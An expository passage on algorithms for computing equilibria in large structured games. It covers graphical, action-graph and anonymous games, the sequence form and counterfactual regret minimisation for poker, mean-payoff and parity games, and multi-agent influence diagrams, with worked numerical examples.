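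Suppose the players are the 20 shopkeepers, each affected by only two neighbours. The derivative for a neighbour's action is a sum of two terms, one for each action of the other neighbour. The derivative for anyone else's action is the expected payoff of b, a sum of four terms that the solver can compute once and copy. The derivatives then take 480 terms in total.

The solver follows the same path and returns the same equilibria, because only the routine that computes expected payoffs has changed. Jiang (2011), in *Representing and Reasoning with Large Games*, calls this a black-box approach. The same solver works for any type of game that has a fast routine of this kind.

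### Graphical games with many loops

Blum and colleagues tested this approach on graphical games. If each player has a bounded number of neighbours, each step takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of players, however many loops the graph has. The tree-based algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth. But no theorem gives a useful limit on the number of steps Blum and colleagues' approach needs.

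In one set of games, landowners on both sides of a road each decide whether to build a factory, houses or a shopping centre, and their payoffs depend on what the adjacent landowners build. In other sets, the players form a ring or a square grid. Each player has three actions, and most of the games have random payoffs. For each type and size, Blum and colleagues solved 20 games and compared their method with an approximate algorithm by David Vickrey and Daphne Koller.

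The continuation method found equilibria with regret of at most 10⁻¹², close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The approximate algorithm's average error was about 0.01 on the random road and grid games and 0.03 on the rings. On grids, where treewidth grows with the size of the game, the continuation method was much faster. On roads and rings it was faster for small games, but its running time grew more quickly with game size. The continuation method could handle games with up to 45 players, whose full tables would cover about 3 × 10²¹ combinations of actions.

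In 29% of the games, the path-following solver had to restart at least once with new random values, usually because numerical errors had made it cycle. Starting from a polymatrix approximation cut the total time substantially, although in 18 large games the approximation failed after ten attempts.

On large rings, nearly every new run found equilibria that earlier runs had missed. A few runs therefore give little idea of how many equilibria a large game has. Blum and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a graphical game has a second equilibrium is NP-hard, even if each player has two actions and at most four other players affect each payoff.

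### When only the numbers matter

A graph of players does not help when any player might affect any other. Suppose n companies each choose one of 25 city blocks for a coffee shop, or decide not to open one. Two companies compete strongly if they choose the same block and weakly if their blocks are far apart. Any two companies could end up competing strongly, so a graphical game would have to link every pair.

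A company cares how many rivals are nearby, not which ones they are. Action-graph games, which Navin Bhat and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced in 2004, make use of this by having each point in the graph represent an action instead of a player. Each player chooses one of the points available to them, and their payoff depends on that point and on how many players chose each of the points linked to it.

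Any game can be written in this form without becoming longer than its payoff table, if we give every player separate points. The form saves space when players share actions or when each action has few links. Graphical games and symmetric games keep their short descriptions in this form. Polymatrix and congestion games do too if we extend the form to handle payoffs that are sums.

In Jiang's version of the coffee-shop game, a company's payoff depends on the number of shops in its own block, in the surrounding blocks and everywhere else. Listing a payoff for every possible set of counts over 25 blocks would still take about 10²⁴ numbers per block with 80 companies. Jiang therefore adds points to the graph that nobody can choose and that hold totals, such as the number of shops in the surrounding blocks. Each block's payoff then depends on three numbers, which can take only

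n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6

combinations of values, or 88,560 for 80 companies. The whole game needs about two million payoffs, while the full table would need about 10¹¹⁵.

### Adding one player at a time

A short description is useful only if solvers can work with it directly. When the players randomise, a company's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs over all possible counts, weighted by their probabilities. Computing these probabilities by going through every combination of actions would take exponential time. Jiang's algorithm avoids this by adding the players one at a time and updating the probabilities after each.

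Suppose three rivals choose a particular block with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and we want to know how many will choose it.

| Rivals included | None there | One there | Two there | Three there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| First two | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | – |
| All three | 1/4 | 11/24 | 1/4 | 1/24 |

Each entry is computed from the row above. Exactly one of the three rivals is there if one of the first two is there and the third is not, or if only the third is there, so the probability is 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 11/24. With 79 rivals there are 2⁷⁹ combinations of who is there, but only 80 possible counts.

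For the full coffee-shop game, the algorithm tracks the three totals together. This works because the players randomise independently and each player's effect on the totals does not depend on what the other players do. The same method works for some summaries other than totals, such as the highest bid in an auction.

If an action has d related actions and C possible sets of counts, computing its expected payoff takes time proportional to

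nA + nd²C,

where n is the number of players and A is the total number of different actions. This is polynomial in the length of the game's description. For coffee shops with the added totals, the time grows like nA + n⁴.

Jiang compared the new algorithm with GameTracer, a package that uses full payoff tables. On the 25-block coffee-shop game, GameTracer was faster for very few players but ran out of memory with more than five, while the new algorithm computed an expected payoff for 80 players in about a second. In another game, players choose a field of study and a level of education, 13 options in all, and compete for jobs with those who made similar choices. GameTracer ran out of memory with more than six players, while the new algorithm took about a quarter of a second with 24 players.

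Jiang and colleagues took 14.3 minutes to find an equilibrium of the largest game they solved, which had 20 players with 13 actions each. Its full payoff table would contain about 4 × 10²³ numbers. In *Solving large structured games*, Jiang (2016) reports that Gambit now reads action-graph games and that most of its solvers, including the continuation, simplicial and logit methods, can use the faster payoff calculation.

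Finding an equilibrium of an action-graph game is still PPAD-complete. Because the problem is in PPAD, a computer can quickly convert the game into a two-player game whose size is polynomial in the short description. Constantinos Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou proved that such a conversion exists whenever a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications computes the expected payoffs. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, but Jiang gives a polynomial-time algorithm for symmetric action-graph games whose graph of actions has bounded treewidth.

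### Symmetric and anonymous games

Nash proved that every symmetric game, in which exchanging the players' roles changes nothing, has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy. We can therefore look for one strategy instead of n.

Suppose n neighbours notice a broken street light. Each gets 1 if anyone reports it, and anyone who reports it loses 1/4. If each neighbour reports with probability p, a neighbour expects 3/4 from reporting and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ from waiting. These are equal when (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4, so p is 1/2 with three neighbours and about 0.07 with 21. The equation has one unknown, p, for any number of neighbours.

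A symmetric equilibrium of a game with m actions has at most m unknown probabilities and 2ᵐ − 1 supports to try. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this to find a symmetric equilibrium in polynomial time when the game has many players but few actions. The method does not help when there are many actions. Finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, because any two-player game reduces to a symmetric one.

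In anonymous games, players care only about how many others choose each action, but payoffs can differ between players. For example, one company may value a busy street more than another. There may then be no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, so the number of unknowns again grows with the number of players.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that approximate equilibria can nevertheless be found in time polynomial in the number of players if the number of actions and the error ε are fixed. They proved this for two actions in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007) and for any fixed number in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008).

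The algorithm restricts the players to a grid of mixed strategies, treats each grid strategy as a single action, and looks for an approximate pure equilibrium of the resulting game. Because the game is anonymous, the algorithm can search over how many players use each grid strategy instead of which players do. The difficult part of the proof is showing that rounding everyone's strategy to the grid barely changes the probabilities of how many players choose each original action, even with a huge number of players. Careful rounding makes many of the small changes cancel out.

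Later algorithms are faster. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) reports that, for a fixed number of actions, the exponent of n in the running time need not grow as ε shrinks. For games with two actions, Paul Goldberg and Stefano Turchetta found a polynomial-time algorithm whose error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) as the number of players n grows.

Nearly exact equilibria remain hard to find. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete with seven actions if the error must be exponentially small in the number of players. Three of the seven actions in the proof can be merged, so five are enough. This is consistent with the approximation algorithms, which become slow long before the error is that small. In graphical games, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-complete even at a fixed error, so having many players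 is less of an obstacle when only the number choosing each action matters.

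## How is a game of several moves solved without listing every plan?

In most of the games so far, the players choose once and at the same time. In a card game or a wage negotiation, they move several times and react to what they have seen. We can still write such a game as a payoff table if each row or column is a complete plan, with a choice for every situation the player might face. But a player with 20 separate two-way decisions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans, and if the opponent has as many, the table has about 10¹² cells. Linear programming solves a zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the table, but Jiang (2004) points out in *Computational Techniques for Finding Nash Equilibria of Perfect Recall Games* that this time is exponential in the size of the game's natural description.

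### Game trees

A game tree, or extensive form, is the natural way to describe a game of several moves. It starts at a single point, the root. At each branching point, either a player chooses a branch or one is drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Every player receives a payoff at each end of the tree.

In a small poker game, Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Alice draws a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and looks at it. She can fold and lose her chip, or bet a second chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding a second chip. If he calls, Alice wins the pot if her card is high, and Bob wins it otherwise. Alice's gains in chips are as follows, and Bob's are the opposite.

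| Alice's card | Alice folds | Alice bets, Bob folds | Alice bets, Bob calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | −1 | 1 | −2 |

When Alice bets, Bob could be at either of two points in the tree, because he hasn't seen the card. These two points form an information set, a group of points that the player to move cannot tell apart. Bob has to choose each move with the same probability at both points. Alice has two information sets, one for each card.

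A player has perfect recall if they never forget their own moves or anything they have observed. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single point, includes everything after it, and doesn't split any information set. The only subgame of the poker game is the whole game, because the part that follows a high card contains only one of the two points in Bob's information set.

### Working backwards

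If the players always know where they are in the tree, as in chess, we can solve the game by working backward from the end. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop next to an existing one. If the newcomer stays away, it gets 0 and the existing shop gets 3. If it opens, the existing shop can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which gives the newcomer −1 and the existing shop 0.

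Backward induction starts with the last decision. The existing shop prefers 1 to 0, so it would share. We replace its decision with the payoffs from sharing. The newcomer then gets 1 from opening and 0 from not opening, so it opens. The method handles each point in the tree once, so its running time is proportional to the tree's size.

The game has other Nash equilibria. In one, the existing shop plans a price war if the newcomer opens, and the newcomer stays away. The newcomer would get −1 by opening, and the existing shop loses nothing by planning a war that never happens. Backward induction omits this equilibrium because the existing shop would not want to start the price war if the newcomer did open. Backward induction finds only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

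The same approach works when some moves are hidden, as long as the game has smaller subgames. We solve the smallest subgames with any method for finding equilibria, replace each with its equilibrium payoffs, and continue towards the root. To list all subgame-perfect equilibria, we find every equilibrium of each subgame and repeat the rest of the calculation for every combination of these equilibria. Ten separate subgames with three equilibria each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

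Ties can make the list infinite. If the existing shop also got 1 from a price war, it could start the war with any probability p. The newcomer would open if p is below 1/2, stay away if p is above 1/2, and be indifferent if p is exactly 1/2.

### Sequences instead of plans

Backward induction doesn't help with the poker game because it has no smaller subgames. The sequence form still avoids listing every plan. It describes a player's strategy using sequences, each of which lists the player's own moves on the way to a point in the tree. Von Stengel traces the idea to four independent sources between 1962 and 1996.

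With perfect recall, exactly one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of their information sets, and each choice there adds one move to that sequence. A player with 20 two-way decisions therefore has only 41 sequences, two for each decision plus the empty sequence at the start of the game.

The realisation weight of a sequence is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes its moves. Suppose a player first chooses a or b, and after b later chooses e or f. The weights must satisfy

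x_a + x_b = 1 and x_be + x_bf = x_b.

If x_b is 0.6 and x_be is 0.15, the player who has chosen b then chooses e with probability 0.15/0.6 = 1/4. Every tree with perfect recall gives linear constraints like these, one for each information set.

The probability of reaching an end of the tree is the product of the two players' weights and the probabilities of the chance moves on the way. Each player's expected payoff is therefore linear in their own weights, just as it is in the probabilities of a mixed strategy in a payoff table. The linear program for zero-sum games still works, with more constraints on each player's strategy.

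In the poker game, the payoffs to Alice, multiplied by the probability 1/2 of each card, are as follows.

| Alice's sequence | Weight | Bob doesn't move | Bob calls | Bob folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet a high card | p | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fold a high card | p′ | −1/2 | – | – |
| Bet a low card | q | – | −1 | 1/2 |
| Fold a low card | q′ | −1/2 | – | – |

Let v be the least that Alice's bets can earn her, whatever Bob does. Her program is to

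maximise v − p′/2 − q′/2, subject to p − q ≥ v, p/2 + q/2 ≥ v, p + p′ = 1 and q + q′ = 1,

with non-negative weights. The first inequality covers a call by Bob and the second covers a fold. The solution is p = 1 and q = 1/3, so Alice always bets a high card and bluffs with a third of her low cards. This gives v = 2/3, and after subtracting q′/2 = 1/3 for the low cards she folds, she expects to win 1/3 of a chip per hand.

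Bob's program has one unknown for each of Alice's information sets, s for a high card and t for a low one. These limit what Alice can earn there. If Bob calls with probability c and folds with probability d, he has to

minimise s + t, subject to s ≥ c + d/2, s ≥ −1/2, t ≥ −c + d/2, t ≥ −1/2 and c + d = 1,

with c and d non-negative. The solution is c = 2/3, s = 5/6 and t = −1/2, which again gives Alice 1/3 of a chip. Bob calls just often enough that bluffing with a low card is worth the same to Alice as folding it.

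The number of unknowns and constraints grows in proportion to the size of the game tree, so we can solve two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in polynomial time.

In other two-player games, each player has unknowns like s and t, and each of their sequences has an inequality. At an equilibrium, every sequence must have zero weight or an inequality that holds with equality. In the poker game, for example, folding a high card has zero weight, and the two sides of its inequality differ by 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3. Alice's other three sequences have positive weight, and their inequalities hold with equality. This condition is the sequence-form version of the test that every action in use must be a best response.

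Linear conditions combined with such either-or conditions form a linear complementarity problem. Carlton Lemke's algorithm, which is related to Lemke–Howson, solves it by pivoting from corner to corner, though it may need exponentially many pivots. For games with more players, Jiang notes that Govindan and Wilson's continuation method also works on the sequence form.

The conditions do not restrict what players do at information sets that their own moves rule out, and they also allow threats that never have to be carried out. A solver could therefore return the equilibrium with the planned price war. Solving one subgame at a time with the sequence form, starting from the end of the tree, avoids this.

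### What goes wrong without perfect recall

Suppose Alice chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses left or right again. Bob guesses a side without seeing either choice. Alice wins 1 from Bob if her two choices match and Bob guesses the other side, and otherwise nobody pays.

If Alice tosses one coin before the game to decide between "left twice" and "right twice", she wins half the time whatever Bob guesses. If she has to randomise separately at each decision, Bob can always keep her chance of winning to 1/4 or less. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that players with perfect recall lose nothing by randomising separately, but Alice lacks perfect recall in this game.

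With separate randomisation, the game has no equilibrium. Whatever Bob does, either "left twice" or "right twice" wins at least half the time, so Alice's payoff in any equilibrium would be at least 1/2. But Bob can always reduce her payoff to 1/4, so he would have a reason to switch.

The sequence form fails here because two different sequences lead to Alice's second decision. The probability of "left twice" is now a product of two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding an optimal strategy without perfect recall is NP-hard. Two bridge partners treated as one player lack perfect recall, because neither can see the other's cards.

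### Learning one decision at a time

Some games are too large even for the sequence form, because a linear-programming solver has to keep the whole program in memory. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which plays the game against itself many times and adjusts the strategy at each information set separately.

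In each round, CFR calculates what each action at an information set would earn if the player had played to reach that set. It weights this value by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves allow this. An action's regret for the round is its weighted value minus that of the player's current mixture. CFR adds up each action's regrets over the rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

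In the poker game, suppose both players start by choosing evenly, and consider Alice's decision with a low card. The card is low half the time, so the calculation goes as follows:

1. Betting is worth 1/2 · (1/2 · 1 − 1/2 · 2) = −1/4 and folding is worth −1/2. Alice's mixture is worth −3/8, so her regret is 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for folding.
2. Alice therefore always bets in the second round. Bob's regrets lead him to always call. Betting is now worth −1 and folding −1/2, so Alice's regret is 0 for betting and 1/2 for folding.
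3. Her totals are now 1/8 for betting and 3/8 for folding, so in the third round she bets a low card with probability 1/4.

The strategies can keep changing from round to round, but the players' realisation weights, averaged over all rounds, approach an equilibrium. In this game, the average probability of betting with a low card approaches 1/3.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the game as a whole is at most the sum of their positive regrets at the separate information sets. With I information sets, at most A actions at each, and payoffs that differ by at most Δ, the average regret after T rounds is at most

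Δ · I · √A / √T.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from their average strategy. By this bound, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes perfect recall. CFR stores only two numbers for each action at each information set, the action's total regret and its contribution to the average strategy.

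The first version solved simplified forms of poker with about 10¹² positions. In 2015, Bowling, Neil Burch, Johanson and Oskari Tammelin used a faster variant to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ positions and 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits. The best possible opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) per hand against their strategy. They call the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to show that the strategy isn't exact.

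Computers can play far larger games well without solving them. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reached a vastly superhuman level at Stratego, a board game with a huge amount of hidden information, for a few thousand dollars. But strong results against people don't show how much a perfect opponent could win against the program. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2026) calculated that amount exactly for five large games. In over 7,000 training runs, neural-network methods based on CFR did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which make actions that turn out well more likely.

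CFR has no such guarantee with three or more players, or with two whose interests are not directly opposed. Like the learning rules for payoff tables, it is then guaranteed only to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker using a form of CFR, but nobody has shown that its strategy is close to an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not protect a player from losing to five opponents who play differently.

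### Correlated equilibrium with sealed envelopes

An ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree is unwieldy because the mediator recommends a complete plan to each player at the start. If two players each have 20 two-way decisions, the equilibrium must assign a probability to each of about 10¹² pairs of plans.

Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 2008. The mediator still draws a recommendation for every information set in advance, but players learn each one only when they reach that set. A player who disobeys receives no more recommendations. Players know less when they decide whether to obey, so this concept allows every outcome of an ordinary correlated equilibrium and sometimes others.

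For two players with perfect recall and no chance moves, a polynomial number of linear constraints describes all these equilibria. The unknowns are probabilities for pairs of sequences, at most 41 · 41 = 1,681 in the example. A linear program then finds the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. With chance moves, finding that equilibrium is NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium of this kind, whatever its payoff, takes polynomial time for any number of players, using a version of the "ellipsoid against hope" method. Andrea Celli, Alberto Marchesi, Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti showed in 2020 that players can learn one through repeated play, by minimising a finer kind of regret than CFR does.

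The main cost is a more demanding mediator, who has to stay throughout the game and know when each player reaches a decision.

### Games that can go on for ever

Some games have no last move to work backwards from. In a mean-payoff game, Alice and Bob move a token along arrows between a finite number of positions. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow. Each arrow has a payment from Bob to Alice, and Alice wants the highest long-run average payment.

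For example, suppose Alice can keep the token at her own position and receive 1 from Bob per move, or send it to Bob's position and receive 6. Bob can keep it there and pay Alice 3 per move, or send it back and receive 2 from her. If the token keeps going back and forth, Alice receives an average of (6 − 2)/2 = 2 per move. Bob prefers paying 2 to paying 3, and Alice prefers receiving 2 to receiving 1, so the value of the game is 2.

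Dorfman and Zwick (2026) explain in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that both players have optimal strategies that always choose the same arrow at a given position. There are still exponentially many such strategies, but once we fix one player's, we can find the other's best response in polynomial time. A good strategy for Alice is therefore a short proof that the value is at least some number, and a good strategy for Bob is a short proof that it is lower. As with Nash equilibria, the problem is therefore almost certainly not NP-complete, but nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies is essentially as hard as solving the game, even for someone who already knows the value of every position.

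In a parity game, each position has a whole number, and Alice wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even. We can turn a parity game with n positions into a mean-payoff game by setting the payment for leaving a position numbered p to (−n)^p. The payment for the largest number on any cycle then outweighs all the others combined, so the average is positive exactly when that number is even. Computer scientists use parity games to check whether systems meet their specifications. Stochastic games add positions where the next arrow is random.

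In 2017, Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games, which *Favorite Theorems* (2024) counts among the decade's best results. Their techniques did not lead to a similar speed-up for mean-payoff games. The known algorithms for these games either were fast only when the payments were small numbers or took subexponential time, which is less than exponential but far more than quasi-polynomial. The fastest of these used randomness, and *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, July 2026) improved its running-time guarantee. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) describes the first deterministic subexponential algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows like the square root of the number of positions.

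Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one night in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games runs in time 2^O((log L)²) on an input of length L.

The same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, solved stochastic games in quasi-polynomial time with a different method. They start from discounted games, in which later payments count slightly less. The value of a position is the best available sum of a payment and the discounted value of the next position. Repeatedly recalculating all the values by this rule brings them closer to the correct ones, but it can take exponentially many rounds if the discount is tiny. Soleymani and Farina instead enclose the unknown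 values in a cube and shorten every side by an eighth in each round. To decide which faces to move, they repeatedly solve problems with at most half as many unknowns.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, November 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games with a fixed number of chance positions. Ordinary mean-payoff games have no chance positions, so the algorithm covers all of them, and therefore parity games too. It works with a discounted version of the game and keeps one strategy for each player. Alice's strategy guarantees a lower limit on each position's value, and Bob's guarantees an upper limit. Each round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the limits. Lu and colleagues prove that the gap must reach zero after polynomially many rounds, however large the payments are. The method uses a construction from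 OpenAI's work on linear programming.

The algorithm handles a chance position by replacing it with an unknown fixed value and solving the simpler game repeatedly to find that value. Each replacement roughly squares the running time, so a game of size N with k chance positions takes time N^O(2ᵏ). *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, which can have any number of chance positions.

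These polynomial-time algorithms require players to take turns. In the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, both players move simultaneously at each position, and Soleymani and Farina's method approximates the values of these games in quasi-polynomial time. If a game with simultaneous moves is not zero-sum, solving it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table, because any such table is a stochastic game that ends after one move.

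## How does knowing which decisions depend on which split a game into parts?

Working backwards is fast when a game tree contains smaller subgames. The poker game contains none, so we had to solve it as a whole. But we can solve some games one decision at a time even though their trees look just as indivisible. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced a way of drawing games that reveals this.

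In their main example, Alice is thinking of building a patio behind her house. The patio would be worth more with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view. Alice can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is sick, and he can pay a tree doctor to improve its chances of surviving the winter. Alice then decides whether to build. She knows whether a doctor came, but she can't see how healthy the tree is.

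### Drawing the game

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has three kinds of nodes, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each chance node takes a random value, with fixed probabilities that depend on the values of the nodes pointing to it. A player chooses the value of each decision node, and the arrows into it come from the nodes whose values that player knows at the time. Each payoff node gives one player a number that depends on the values of the nodes pointing to it, and a player's total payoff is the sum of the numbers from that player's payoff nodes.

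| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | Alice's decision | – |
| Sick | chance | Poison |
| Doctor | Bob's decision | Sick |
| Patio | Alice's decision | Poison, Doctor |
| Dead | chance | Sick, Doctor |
| View | Alice's payoff | Dead, Patio |
| Fee | Bob's payoff | Doctor |
| Garden | Bob's payoff | Dead |

A decision rule gives the probability of each action for every combination of things the player might know. Bob's rule covers two cases, a sick tree and a healthy one, and Alice's rule for the patio covers four. Once every decision has a rule, every node has probabilities, and the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, a standard model for calculating how likely events are.

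The game tree for this story branches on Poison, Sick, Doctor and Patio, so it has 16 endpoints. Bob doesn't know whether Alice poisoned the tree, so each of his information sets contains one point where she did and one where she didn't. Alice doesn't know whether the tree is sick when she decides on the patio, so her information sets there contain both possibilities. Any smaller part of the game tree would split one of these information sets, so the only subgame is the whole game.

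Bob doesn't know why the tree is sick, but he has no use for that information, because a sick tree's chance of survival doesn't depend on the cause. This is easy to see in the diagram, where no arrow leads from Poison to Dead, but not in the game tree.

### When one decision relies on another

Decision A relies on decision B if the best rule at A can depend on the rule used at B. B is then strategically relevant to A. A player can know what another player did without knowing their rule, as the example illustrates with invented numbers.

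Suppose the tree falls sick with probability 3/4 if Alice poisons it and 1/4 if she doesn't. A healthy tree always survives. A sick tree dies with probability 3/4, or 1/4 if a doctor treats it. Building the patio gives Alice a payoff of 7 if the tree dies and −1 if it survives. Not building gives her 0.

Now suppose Alice has not poisoned the tree, and a doctor comes. If Bob's rule is to call a doctor only for a sick tree, the tree must be sick. It dies with probability 1/4, so the average payoff from building is 7 · 1/4 − 3/4 = 1. If Bob's rule is to call a doctor every year, Alice learns nothing from the visit. The tree dies with probability 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, and the average payoff from building is 7/16 − 15/16 = −1/2. Alice sees the same visit in both cases but should build only in the first, so Patio relies on Doctor.

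Koller and Milch found a test for this that uses only the arrows, which they call s-reachability. To test whether decision D relies on decision E:

1. Add an extra node with an arrow into E, to represent the choice of rule at E.
2. Treat D, and everything the player observes before making it, as known.
3. Look for a path from the extra node to a payoff that belongs to D's owner and that D can affect. The path may follow arrows forwards or backwards, but it must carry influence.

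A path carries influence if the influence can pass through every node on it. If two of the path's arrows point into the same node, influence can pass through that node only if the node, or another node reachable from it by following the arrows, is known. Influence can pass through any other node on the path only if that node is not known.

By the familiar second half of the rule, influence from Poison stops at Sick because Bob knows that the tree is sick. The first half applies to two causes of the same event. Bob's decision rule and the tree's health are unrelated, but both affect whether a doctor comes. If Alice knows that a doctor came, learning Bob's decision rule changes what she should believe about the tree's health.

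The example has six pairs of decisions to test.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does Doctor rely on Poison? | no | the path through Sick stops there because Sick is known; other paths stop where arrows meet at Patio or View, which are unknown |
| Does Doctor rely on Patio? | no | every path stops where arrows meet at Patio or View |
| Does Patio rely on Doctor? | yes | rule → Doctor ← Sick → Dead → View, with Doctor known |
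| Does Patio rely on Poison? | no | every path stops at Poison, which is known |
| Does Poison rely on Doctor? | yes | rule → Doctor → Dead → View |
| Does Poison rely on Patio? | yes | rule → Patio → View |

The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. (Some papers draw the arrows the other way.) Here, arrows lead from Poison to Patio and Doctor, and from Patio to Doctor. The graph has no loops, so we can solve Doctor first, then Patio, then Poison.

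If the test finds no path, the first decision never relies on the second. If it finds a path, the second decision is relevant under some probabilities and payoffs for the same diagram, but not necessarily under the game's actual ones. Testing one decision against all the others takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, and building the whole graph takes quadratic time.

In the poker game, Bob sees Alice's bet but still relies on her rule for betting. Because the bet is known, influence can pass from her rule to the bet, back to the card, and on to Bob's payoff. Alice relies on Bob's rule too, so the relevance graph contains a loop and we can't solve either decision first.

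### Solving one group at a time

When the relevance graph has loops, Koller and Milch group the decisions. Two decisions belong to the same group if we can get from each to the other by following arrows. The groups themselves can't form a loop, because they would then be a single group. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that plays each action with positive probability.
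2. Choose an unsolved group that relies on no other unsolved group.
3. Turn all decisions outside the group into chance nodes that follow their current rules, and find an equilibrium of the game that remains, using any method.
4. Give the group's decisions their equilibrium rules, and return to step 2 until no groups are left.

In the tree-poisoning game, each group is a single decision. Suppose Bob loses 4 if the tree dies and pays 1 for a doctor. If the tree is sick, he loses 1 + 4 · 1/4 = 2 on average by calling and 4 · 3/4 = 3 by not calling, so he calls. If the tree is healthy, he doesn't call. With this rule fixed, Alice can infer that the tree is sick if a doctor comes and healthy otherwise. She gains 1 by building if the tree is sick and loses 1 by building if it is healthy, so she builds exactly when a doctor comes. This happens with probability 3/4 if she poisons the tree and 1/4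 if she doesn't, so she poisons it.

The arbitrary rules in step 1 matter for cases that never arise in the final equilibrium. When we solve Patio, Alice still poisons the tree only some of the time, so her rule for Patio has to be sensible whether or not she poisoned it.

The three players in the earlier chain A–B–C form two groups, A alone and B with C. B's and C's payoffs depend on each other's choices but not on A's, so we can solve their game of matching pennies first. We then choose A's best response to B's strategy, since A wants to match B.

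### Why the result is an equilibrium

The algorithm solves each group while some other decisions still have arbitrary rules, which it changes later. The earlier solution remains valid because the group doesn't rely on any of the decisions that change. Koller and Milch prove that if several decisions are each irrelevant to a given decision, they are also jointly irrelevant to it. This holds because we can change their rules one at a time, and a rule for the given decision that was optimal before each change is still optimal after it.

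A player also can't gain by changing rules in several groups at once. Suppose Alice does this, and we then restore her original rules one group at a time, in the order the algorithm solved the groups. No step can lower her payoff, because the original rules in each group were a best response given the groups it relies on, and her rules in those are already the original ones. Her remaining changes are all in groups that it doesn't rely on. Her original strategy is therefore at least as good as the one she switched to.

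Koller and Milch's proof assumes perfect recall. A player who remembers everything never relies on their own earlier rules when making a later decision. The same kind of argument, undoing the latest change first, then shows that a player who can't gain by changing any single decision can't gain by changing several.

### Landowners along a road

How long the method takes depends mainly on the size of the largest group. Koller and Milch demonstrate this with the example of a road being built from north to south. Landowners on both sides choose what to build as the road reaches them. Each has private information about their own land and can see what stands on the two plots just to the north, one on each side of the road. Their payoffs depend on what they build and on the plots to the north, south and across the road.

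Each owner relies on the owner across the road and on the next owner to the south, whose choices they can't see. They don't rely on the owners to the north, because they can see those buildings and don't care why the owners chose them. Each group is therefore a pair of owners facing each other. The algorithm starts with the southernmost pair and works north.

If there are three types of building and three possible pieces of private information, the game tree for n owners has 3²ⁿ ends, which is only 6,561 for four owners. But an owner who sees three things with three possible values each has 27 information sets, so 3²⁷ complete plans. The payoff table for four owners would have 3⁶⁰ cells, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

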